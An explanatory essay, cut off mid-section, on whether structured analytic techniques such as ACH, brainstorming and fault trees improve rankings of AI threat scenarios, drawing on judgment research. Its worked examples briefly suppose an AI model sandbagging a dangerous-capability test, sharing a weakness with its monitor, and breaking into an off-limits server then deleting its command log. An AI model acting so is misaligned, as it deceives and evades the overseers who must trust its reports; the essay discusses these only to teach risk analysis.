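# Do Structured Analytic Techniques Improve the Ranking of AI Threat Scenarios?

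## What it takes to rank threat scenarios and to test a ranking method

In emergency planning, threat ranking means deciding which dangers to prepare for first. Governments have long ranked threats such as floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks, and governments and AI developers now rank catastrophes that AI might cause. Some of their methods are structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and less biased. Many of these techniques come from American intelligence agencies, which adopted them with little testing because they seemed sensible.

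### The decision and its terms

A team with a fixed budget and a list of forty ways AI could do serious harm cannot prepare for all of them, so it needs to rank them. Each entry has to be a threat scenario, meaning a chain of events by which AI leads to serious harm, specific enough for someone to give it a probability and a size of loss. For example, "Within ten years a group with no laboratory training follows a chatbot's instructions, makes a pathogen and kills more than 10,000 people" is specific enough, while "AI helps terrorists" is too vague.

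The team then has six jobs. It lists the scenarios, weighs the evidence on each, has someone challenge the first conclusions, scores every scenario for likelihood and harm, combines the scores of several people, and checks whether the ranking holds. Each job has its own methods, such as evidence matrices, devil's advocates, likelihood-impact grids and expert panels. Mistakes in one job carry into the next, and a scenario missing from the list cannot be ranked at all. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a review of what behavioural science could offer US intelligence, likewise concluded that analytic judgements are no better than the weakest step behind them.

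The usual measure for ranking threat scenarios is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. Suppose scenario A has a 2% chance of happening in the next ten years and would cost $500 billion, while scenario B has a 20% chance and would cost $20 billion. Their expected losses are $10 billion and $4 billion, so A ranks first although it is ten times less likely. But nobody knows A's probability well, and if it is below 0.8%, A ranks below B. If the team's experts give estimates for A ranging from 0.5% to 5%, the ranking has poor rank stability, which is the degree to which an ordering survives reasonable changes in its inputs, categories or scoring rule.

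The best order for spending on threats can differ from their order by expected loss. Suppose $100 million would halve the chance of B, saving $2 billion in expected loss, while the same money would cut the chance of A by only a hundredth of its value, saving $100 million. The team should then spend the money on B, even though A has the higher expected loss.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability should occur. Coherence is agreement with the rules of probability. Someone who gives 50%, 40% and 30% to three mutually exclusive outcomes has broken those rules, because the probabilities add up to 120%. A colleague can see that mistake without waiting for any outcome, but coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong.

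Using words instead of numbers hides both kinds of error. The National Research Council gave the example of two mutually exclusive events, one "unlikely" and the other with an "even chance", and asked readers how much they should worry about everything else. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for all US intelligence agencies, defines "unlikely" as 20–45% and "roughly even chance" as 45–55%. Even with these definitions, the probability of everything else could be anywhere from zero to 35%. The scale is worse for the low probabilities that matter for catastrophes. Its lowest phrase, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, so two scenarios with the same wording and the same harm can differ fivefold in expected loss, and the scale has no phrase for anything under 1%.

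### Where the techniques came from

The National Research Council traces structured techniques to Richards Heuer of the CIA. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) applied psychologists' findings about bias in human judgement to intelligence analysis. His best-known remedy is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst scores how well each piece of evidence fits each rival hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The CIA published the book, though the former analyst Douglas MacEachin admits in the foreword that many CIA officers react sceptically to such treatises. For years, using these methods was optional for analysts.

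That changed after the agencies failed to foresee the attacks of September 2001 and, in October 2002, wrongly judged that Iraq had continuing programmes for weapons of mass destruction. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) recounts that several inquiries put most of the blame on the agencies, although many scholars have since blamed policymakers at least as much. Congress responded with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*.

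Neither Section 1017 nor Section 1019 of this law mentions structured techniques, although later writers often claim that the law made them compulsory. Section 1017 requires the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also known as red-team analysis, "as appropriate". Section 1019 requires someone to review finished reports for proper tradecraft, including whether they describe their sources, state their uncertainty and consider alternatives. The firmer duty came from ODNI's standards, which it issued in 2007. Under the 2015 version, analysts "must employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias".

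Training spread the particular methods. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote its own handbook, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), for its foundation courses, as a companion to one from the CIA's school for analysts. In March 2009 the government brought out an unclassified edition of the CIA handbook, *A Tradecraft Primer*, which sorts the techniques into three families:

- Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments easier to see. ACH is one, and so is the key assumptions check, in which analysts write down what they take for granted and question it.
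- Contrarian techniques, such as devil's advocacy, attack the prevailing view.
- Imaginative techniques, such as structured brainstorming, look for new perspectives and scenarios.

The team with forty scenarios can use these families of techniques to list scenarios, weigh evidence and challenge judgments, but not to multiply a likelihood by a loss or combine ten experts' numbers. The methods for those two tasks come from risk management and forecasting research and have a different record of testing.

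For *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 and found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its work. The few relevant experiments were old and had mixed results. The techniques did have what Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson called face validity, meaning that each targets a proven flaw in human thinking and appears to correct it. But Heuer told a National Academies committee in December 2009 that the agencies had tested the techniques only by using them, and "I think we all agree that's not adequate" (excerpted in the blog post *Heuer: How To Fix Intelligence Analysis With Structured Methods*, 2010).

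Structured analytic techniques are still part of intelligence analysis. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose that analysts use forecasting methods alongside these techniques, and say explicitly that forecasting should not replace them.

### Four things "it works" can mean

Someone who says a technique works may mean that it produces more accurate probabilities, a more accurate ranking, more agreement or transparency, or better decisions. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

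A panel can easily rank scenarios correctly while misjudging their probabilities, or estimate the probabilities closely and still get the order wrong. Suppose two equally harmful scenarios have true probabilities of 2% and 3%. If one panel estimates 20% and 30%, its estimates are ten times too high but its ranking is correct. A second panel that estimates 3% and 2% is off by only one percentage point on each, but ranks them in the wrong order. The first panel gives better advice on which scenario to prepare for first, but much worse advice on how large the whole budget should be.

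Agreement and transparency are the easiest to show. Marcoci and colleagues point out that trusting ODNI's standards means assuming that different reviewers apply them consistently, that reports which score well on them are well reasoned, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements. Their two experiments addressed consistency and reasoning, but not accuracy. After basic training, reviewers agreed with one another at least fairly well, and their marks correlated at least moderately with those of experts. The results differed markedly between two ways of adding up the marks.

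Defenders of structured techniques often rest their case on transparency rather than accuracy. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that the techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning transparent and defensible, even if they improve accuracy only modestly, since a written record lets others review the judgement and learn from it. That seems right. But Gustafson also holds that the discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, which is a claim about accuracy that a written record cannot support. Ten people who fill in the same faulty grid in the same way will agree completely, but their agreement does not show that the result is accurate. It can instead produce false confidence, meaning certainty or apparent precision that a method adds without adding accuracy.

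Better decisions are the least direct benefit of a technique, because they depend on someone acting on the analysis. Marcoci and colleagues describe the case of Curve Ball, the main source for the belief that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. The one US intelligence official who had met him warned the CIA about his credibility. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraqi task force replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curve Ball had or hadn't said. If the deputy chief was right, an evidence matrix would not have changed the decision to go to war.

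### Three ways to score accuracy

Mean absolute error is the average distance between a person's probabilities and the correct ones. It suits laboratory problems in which the experimenter can calculate the correct probabilities. If the correct probabilities of four hypotheses are 10%, 10%, 30% and 50%, and an analyst answers 5%, 20%, 35% and 40%, the errors are 5, 10, 5 and 10 points, and the mean absolute error is 7.5 points.

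Outside the laboratory nobody knows the correct probability, only whether the event happened. The Brier score compares the forecast with that outcome. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the forecast, square the difference, and average over all forecasts. Someone gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't. The squared differences are 0.04 and 0.09, so the score is 0.065. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Some researchers use a version that comes out twice as large.)

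The Brier score distinguishes poorly between accurate and inaccurate forecasts of rare events. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who says 5% has an expected score of 0.0115. The scores differ by only 0.0016, even though the second forecaster overstates the expected loss fivefold.

Rank correlation compares two orders and ignores the probabilities. The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a scenario's two ranks and *n* is the number of scenarios. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Suppose a method ranks five scenarios correctly except that it swaps the top two. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Swapping the bottom two also gives 0.9. For a team that can prepare for only one scenario, the first mistake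 is serious and the second makes no difference. Rank correlation therefore doesn't quite measure what that team needs to know.

### The missing outcomes

Brier scores need outcomes, and a rank correlation needs a true order to compare with. There is very little of either for AI catastrophes. If thirty independent scenarios each have a 1% chance of happening in a decade, there is a 74% chance that none of them happens. If each has a 5% chance, there is still a 21% chance that none happens. Ten uneventful years therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about three and a half, and they provide almost no evidence about which of the thirty should have ranked first. If none of the scenarios happens, the forecaster who gave the lowest probabilities gets the best Brier score, whether or not their reasoning was good.

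Defences also make it harder to check a ranking against what happens. Suppose a team correctly estimates that scenario A has a 10% chance of happening and scenario B a 5% chance, and that both would do equal harm. It spends its budget on A, which cuts A's probability to 2% and leaves B more likely. If B then happens, the ranking will look mistaken, even though it was correct and the money was well spent. A forecaster can avoid this problem by estimating each probability on the assumption that nobody takes new precautions, but once somebody does, there is no outcome to score the forecast against.

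Heuer had raised similar doubts about testing in his 2009 talk. He said that testing accuracy requires a way to measure it; that intelligence judgements are nearly always probabilities, so a single outcome cannot refute them; that the techniques work best in groups, which are hard to study; and that analysts trust their own experience over research. The blog post disagreed, citing the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work on scoring forecasts showed that testing is possible and costs little compared with what the agencies spend. The blog post's argument is stronger for ordinary political questions, because researchers can score a set of two hundred 70% forecasts and can run experiments on groups. Heuer's doubt about whether accuracy can be measured at all is much harder to answer for AI catastrophes.

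Artner and colleagues distinguish puzzles, which are factual questions that someone could in principle answer, from mysteries, which concern events that have not yet happened. An AI threat scenario usually contains some of each. For example, a trial can settle the puzzle of whether a present-day model gives a novice useful help in the laboratory, but whether anyone will try to use that help in an attack is a mystery. Testing a method on the puzzles in a scenario therefore gives indirect evidence about how far to trust it on the mysteries, because a method that does badly on the puzzles deserves little trust on the rest.

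Researchers can also set artificial problems with a known answer, as in several experiments on ACH, or score forecasts of events a few months away, as in forecasting tournaments. Both kinds of test provide better evidence about a method than its face validity does. Unlike novel catastrophes, though, artificial problems come with the evidence participants need, and tournament questions mostly concern events common enough to produce a score.

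Some checks don't require known outcomes. A team can test its probabilities for coherence, or give the same file to two groups and compare their rankings. If the groups disagree about which scenario comes first, at least one of them is wrong. The National Research Council also recommends sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary an assumption and see how much the answer changes. Its example is assuming economic growth of 7% instead of 3%. The team with forty scenarios might vary the number of people it assumes are able and willing to misuse a model.

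Whichever test a team uses, it has to write down its forecast beforehand and make it specific enough that it could fail. The National Research Council warns that people give themselves the benefit of the doubt when a forecast is ambiguous, and that after the event they exaggerate how much they knew. For example, a later reader could score a forecast of "a 3% chance, by the end of 2030, of an AI-enabled attack that kills more than 1,000 people", but "AI-enabled attacks will become a growing concern" is too vague to score.

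## Drawing up the list of scenarios

Most teams use a mix of four methods to come up with scenarios. In brainstorming, people list as many threats as they can and leave criticism for later. A taxonomy gives the team categories to fill in, such as misuse and accidents. In scenario writing, someone tells a story that leads from the present to a disaster. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster. It represents the causes of a system failure in terms of failures of the system's components, as Andrews and Lunt explain in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*. Engineers also use fault trees for calculations, but a team can use one just to list causes.

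Any of these methods can miss a threat. They also affect the probabilities people give to the threats they do list, so two teams with the same beliefs can rank threats differently because they divided the possibilities differently.

### Brainstorming alone or together

Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed the research on twelve structured techniques. It found moderate to strong evidence for brainstorming, but also that people are less creative when they work face to face. Researchers test this by comparing, for example, five people who talk together with five who work alone, pool their ideas and remove the duplicates. Coulthart's own experiment also suggested that working face to face reduces creativity, but it had only 21 graduate students, so it adds little evidence.

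Brainstorming aloud in a group seems to reduce the number of ideas mainly because only one person can talk at a time. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe put people in separate rooms and let some of them speak only when nobody else in their group was speaking. Those people produced far fewer ideas than people who could speak whenever they liked. A team of ten should therefore write down their scenarios individually before discussing them.

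Experiments like these mostly count ideas, often about everyday problems, and a team that lists a hundred threats can still miss the worst one. But waiting for a turn to speak should make people lose ideas whatever the topic, and writing ideas down first takes little effort, so this advice probably carries over to AI threats.

People working alone are still biased towards threats that are easy to remember. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. Their average estimates were about 5,600 for homicide and 1,500 for diabetes. The true figures were about 18,900 and 39,000, so they ranked the two in the wrong order. Over the months that researchers sampled, two American newspapers reported 486 deaths from homicide and one from diabetes.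 Slovic and colleagues leave open whether the press shaped people's beliefs or followed their interests. Either way, a list of AI threats that people write from memory will probably favour the dramatic ones.

### Borrowing a taxonomy

A team can use a taxonomy to find threats it forgot to list. The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, released in 2024, lists 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks and classifies them by cause and by subject. The causal scheme covers whether a human or an AI system acts, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The subject scheme has seven domains and 23 subdomains.

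Such a collection is a good source of entries, but its categories were not made for ranking catastrophes. One subdomain covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, while discrimination and toxic content are split across three. A team that wrote one scenario for each subdomain would put engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids in a single entry. Categories can also overlap, as they did for an expert panel that rated 24 AI risks, so a list may include the same harm twice.

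### Why splitting an entry raises its probability

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why the number of entries matters in *Support Theory* (1994). In ordinary probability theory, a probability belongs to an event. In support theory, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support, *s*(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

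*P*(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If A consists of two mutually exclusive cases, A₁ and A₂, naming them can increase the support:

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁ or A₂) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂).

People tend to give a possibility more total probability when it is split into named parts, which is called the unpacking effect. Suppose "a major AI-aided attack" has a support of 1 and "no such attack" has a support of 9. The judged probability of an attack is then 10%. If someone names four kinds of attack and this doubles the support to 2, the judged probability rises to 2/11, or 18%, even though nobody has learned anything new.

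Doctors show the effect in their own field. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. These add up to 164%. When medical students judged only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%. The physicians therefore gave too little weight to the alternatives that nobody had spelled out, rather than exaggerating whatever outcome they were asked about.

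The wording can change decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with fever and headache. 20% would have ordered one when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions.

The effect can be large for security threats. In two experiments, the psychologist David Mandel (2005) compared undergraduates' forecasts of terrorism with forecasts split into attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by anyone else. The two probabilities should add up to the unsplit forecast, but on average their sum was about 2.4 times as large. Trained intelligence analysts have also given probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

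A team can't correct for this by dividing everything by 2.4, because the effect varies in size and sometimes reverses. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums that were too low as well as too high.

### What happens to missing entries

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice gaps in a list. They showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other groups did the same with a tree that was missing three of the named branches.

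People who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". One shorter version left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Their share should have moved to "all other problems" and raised it to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. People assigned most of the difference to the branches they could still see, raising the battery from 26% to 43% and the fuel system from 19% to 31%.

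Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did somewhat better, though the sample was only 29. They gave "all other problems" 21.5% with the short tree, while the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who know more about a subject are less biased by missing branches but still don't adjust fully. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations and concluded that the bias arises mostly because people don't recall causes that the tree leaves out. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, so a team ranking them should expect to do worse than the mechanics.

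These results are less bad for ranking than they look. Although the shares were wrong, the branches that stayed on the tree kept the same order as on the full tree, both for the mechanics and for the two groups of ordinary people who saw short trees. However, the people who saw the first short tree could not rank the starting system, which came second on the full one. In a second study, people with short trees also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. Similarly, a team with a short list may ask for too small a budget.

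### The pull towards equal shares

Splitting one entry also changes the probabilities people give the others, because they tend to spread probability evenly across entries. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this partition dependence. They suggest that people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories, then adjust too little for what they know. In their five studies, the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

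This bias can reverse a ranking. In a simple model, a person gives each category a probability of *w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*b*, where *n* is the number of categories, *b* is the probability they would give without the bias, and *w* is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and, without the bias, someone would give a 30% chance that the first AI catastrophe, if there is one, is an attack and a 70% chance that it is an accident. With those two categories, they answer 40% for an attack and 60% for an accident. If the list instead has four kinds of attack and one kind of accident, their answers for the four attacks add up to 55% and the accident gets 45%, so attacks now rank above accidents.

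The pull toward an equal share distorts small probabilities most. If the form has five boxes, including one for "none of these", an equal share is 20%. When a scenario's probability is 0.1%, an answer that moves 5% of the way toward the equal share is about 1.1%, or eleven times the scenario's probability.

The evidence for partition dependence is fairly good, though weaker than it once seemed. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four earlier experiments with 603 Americans. In one, the question was either whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, or which day will be hottest, which suggests seven. Most of the effects on stated probabilities appeared again but were smaller. The effect on decisions did not appear consistently. In the original experiment, 23% of people had chosen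 a risky option under one wording and 11% under the other.

### Detailed stories

A detailed story can seem more likely than the broader event that contains it. This is the conjunction fallacy, and it is an error because "A and B" can never be more likely than A alone. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the suspension.

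That experiment is closer to AI threat ranking than most, because it used professionals and very low probabilities. It also shows a difficulty in writing threat scenarios, which have to be specific enough to be given a probability. "A criminal group steals a leading AI model and uses it to shut down a national power grid" is easier to picture than "AI helps someone shut down a national power grid", so it may get a higher probability when it should get a lower one. If the broad event has a 4% chance, and one in ten such events would involve a criminal group with a stolen model, the detailed version has a 0.4% chance.

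Working through many scenarios can make experts' forecasts worse. Philip Tetlock ran such an exercise for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), as Collins recounts in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Experts first judged whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. They then judged a larger set of scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. Their probabilities for these added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", the experts with one big theory, but after adjusting their probabilities to add up to 1.0, they were only as accurate as the hedgehogs.

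### Why write scenarios at all

People find it hard to imagine disasters that have never happened. Slovic and colleagues cite research on people living on flood plains, who treated the floods they remembered as the upper limit of what could happen. AI catastrophes have little precedent, so whoever draws up the list has to invent the scenarios.

Past accidents can suggest scenarios for the list. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. Engineers had counted the systems as independent. A team could similarly ask whether one flaw would disable several AI safeguards at once, for example because the model and its monitor share the same weakness. If the team is asked only how likely the safeguards are to fail, it may never consider that possibility.

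Experimental evidence also supports using scenarios. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of scenario training or probability training, or to no training. People with scenario training forecast world events more accurately than people with none, and people with probability training did better still. For people working alone, Brier scores in a question's first week were 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2.

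This contradicts Tetlock's result less than it seems to. The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, but also to avoid incoherent scenarios and probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Scenarios seem to help people who know about these traps, at least with questions that stay open for about three months. Nobody has shown the same for catastrophes decades away. The safest course is to use stories to find entries for the list, and to estimate the probabilities separately.

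### One entry or four

Suppose a panel lists three equally harmful scenarios for the next ten years: people lose control of an AI system, someone carries out an AI-aided attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and an AI error brings down a power grid. The panel then splits the attack into four kinds and, to keep them from overlapping, asks which kind the first such attack will be. The four probabilities should therefore add up to the attack's original 6%. The numbers are invented, but the increase is close to the one Mandel found.

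| Entry | Attack as one entry | Attack as four entries | Four entries scaled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| AI-aided attack (total) | 6% | 14% | 6% |
| – biological | | 5% | 2.1% |
| – cyber | | 4% | 1.7% |
| – chemical | | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| – drones | | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Power grid failure | 3% | 3% | 3% |

When attacks are listed as one entry, loss of control ranks first. When they are listed as four, attacks rank first if the panel adds those entries together, but loss of control still ranks first if the panel compares entries individually. Further down, biological and cyber attacks rank above the grid failure in the third column and below it in the fourth.

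Scaling back to 6% makes the numbers coherent, but it assumes that the first answer was right. Perhaps the panel forgot about cyberattacks when it said 6%, in which case 14% may be nearer the truth. The panel should ask its members what they thought of the second time that they had missed the first. If someone can name a real route to an attack, the estimate should go up; otherwise, the panel has good reason to go back to 6%. Until this is settled, the panel's estimate for attacks runs from 6% to 14%. Loss of control, at 8%, falls inside that range, so the panel doesn't know which of the two ranks first.

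### Checking a list before scoring it

Every list should have an "everything else" entry, though people will probably give it too little weight. A team can measure the shortfall by repeating the car experiment on itself. It gives half its experts the full list and the other half a list with three of the named scenarios removed, then asks everyone to divide 100 points among the entries according to how likely each is to be the first catastrophe. If the first group gives those three scenarios 20 points and "everything else" 5, the second group should give "everything else" about 25. If the second group gives it only 10, the experts are neglecting scenarios that aren't on their list, and the team should spend more time looking for missing scenarios before it ranks anything.

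The team can also have its experts judge the same scenarios under two groupings, such as by who causes the harm and by what gets damaged. It should use different experts for each grouping, since people who remember their first answers will try to match them. If misuse ranks first under one grouping and third under the other, the ranking depends on the grouping. If the ranking stays the same, the grouping probably isn't responsible for it, although both sets of experts may still have overlooked the same threat.

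Finally, the entries should be at about the same level of detail. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities that are similarly specific, instead of comparing one named disease with all the unnamed others. A list that contains both "AI causes an accident" and "a criminal group uses a stolen model to poison the water supply of a large city" mixes levels of detail. The team can split the first entry into particular accidents or widen the second to cover every AI-aided attack on a water supply, but it should do so before anyone gives either entry a number.

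## Weighing evidence with the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Once a team has settled its list of scenarios, it has to weigh the evidence on each one. Much of that evidence has more than one explanation. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous biology, it may lack the knowledge, the testers may have asked the wrong questions, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. An AI-aided pandemic looks less likely if the first explanation is true than if either of the others is.

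Analysts can use the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to choose between such explanations. Heuer called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Later experiments have mostly found that it does not make judgements more accurate.

### The eight steps

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe the procedure as follows:

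1. List all the possible explanations, or hypotheses. More than about seven become impractical.
2. List the relevant evidence, including anything one would expect to find that is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, rating how well that item fits each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, since it cannot help to choose between them, and reconsider the hypotheses.
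5. Work down the columns and draw a tentative conclusion. The most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items that could be wrong or have another meaning.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, including the ones that lost.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion was wrong.

Heuer designed the procedure to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and overweight evidence for what one already believes. Someone who suspects sabotage will notice every clue that fits sabotage, though most of them may fit an honest mistake just as well. Working along the rows makes the analyst consider whether each clue also fits an honest mistake. Most criticism of the procedure concerns step 5.

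### Counting only the evidence against

In the usual version, analysts rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative ratings. Suppose they rate five items 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 under hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 under hypothesis B. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher, although four of the five items strongly fit A and only one fits B at all. If they added up every rating, A would score 6 and B would score 0.

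The problem is clearer if we treat each rating as the probability of seeing the item when the hypothesis is true: 90% for a rating of 2, 70% for 1, 50% for 0, 30% for −1 and 10% for −2. If the items are independent, the chance of seeing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 6.6%, under A and 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3, or 2.6%, under B. The evidence therefore favours A by 2.5 to 1, but an analyst who follows the scoring rule picks B.

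The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. Popper wrote about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. But "an outsider took control of the model" is a claim about one event. Hardly any single clue could refute it, so an investigator has no good reason to ignore the clues that support it.

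Analysts also have to decide for themselves what "consistent" means. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that one analyst may take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third a general resemblance between the evidence and the hypothesis.

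Even analysts who agree on the meaning can rank the hypotheses differently, depending on how readily they use −2. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count more strongly against B. All three analysts rate each item against A at −1, for a total of −5. The first uses −2 freely, scores B at −6 and ranks A first. The second gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, so A and B tie. The third saves −2 for near-impossibilities, rates each item against B at −1 for a total of −3, and ranks B first.

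### One incident, two methods

Suppose that during a security exercise an AI model breaks into a real company's server. The investigators consider three explanations. The first is misalignment, in which the model knew that the server was off limits and attacked it anyway. The second is a misconfigured test, in which engineers accidentally left the exercise connected to the internet and the model mistook the server for part of the exercise. The third is that an outside attacker had taken control of the model.

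They start with four clues. One is that the server held real customer data, which fits all three explanations equally well, so they remove it at step 4. The table gives their ACH ratings for the other three clues, with the matching probabilities in brackets. All the numbers are invented.

| | Misalignment | Misconfigured test | Outside attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's notes call the server "simulated" | −1 (30%) | 1 (70%) | −1 (30%) |
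| The model deleted its command log | 0 (50%) | −2 (10%) | 0 (50%) |
| There is no trace of an outside login | 2 (90%) | 2 (90%) | −2 (10%) |
| ACH score | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Bayes' rule, equal starting probabilities | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Bayes' rule, starting from 20%, 70% and 10% | 37% | 61% | 2% |

By ACH, misalignment is the most likely explanation, because only one mild clue counts against it.

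Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For each hypothesis *H*, the investigator multiplies its starting probability by the probability of the evidence *E* if *H* were true, then divides by the total of these products for all the hypotheses:

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* | *H*) / Σ *P*(*Hᵢ*) × *P*(*E* | *Hᵢ*).

If the three explanations start out equally likely and the clues are independent, the product for misalignment is 1/3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.045. The products for the other two are 0.021 and 0.005. Dividing 0.045 by the sum of all three gives misalignment a probability of 63%, and the explanations rank in the same order as with ACH.

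But suppose that, of the last hundred incidents like this one, misconfigured tests caused 70, misalignment caused 20 and outside attackers caused 10. These shares are base rates, meaning how common each cause is before anyone looks at the clues. When the investigators start from these rates, a misconfigured test is the most likely explanation, at 61% against 37% for the next. The ACH matrix has no place for base rates, so its users in effect treat all the explanations as equally common.

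The investigators don't need exact base rates. Together, the three clues favour misalignment over a misconfigured test by about 2.1 to 1, so a misconfigured test is still the more likely explanation if it is more than 2.1 times as common a cause as misalignment. They can concentrate on whether it is.

The two methods also treat new supporting evidence differently. Suppose the investigators discover that the written instructions told the model that every machine it could reach was part of the exercise. They judge this 90% likely if the test was misconfigured and 50% likely under each of the other explanations. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a misconfigured test rises from 61% to 74%. The ACH scores don't change, because ratings of 2 and 0 both add nothing to them.

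Bayes' rule also has weaknesses. Investigators have to guess most of the probabilities, and if two clues overlap, multiplying their probabilities counts the shared information twice. For a new kind of AI incident, there may not be a hundred earlier cases to draw on. Still, colleagues can challenge a written guess of 70%, whereas they can easily miss the assumption of equal base rates in an ACH matrix.

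### A trial with fifty analysts

The most informative test of ACH used a problem whose answer the researchers could calculate. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) report a randomised trial with 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. Half had a half-day of training in ACH and then had to use it. The other half worked however they liked and had the training afterwards.

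Each analyst judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts knew twelve facts about him, such as whether he was under 40 and which languages he spoke, and they knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives the four tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, so the third tribe was the right choice, though the fourth was the largest.

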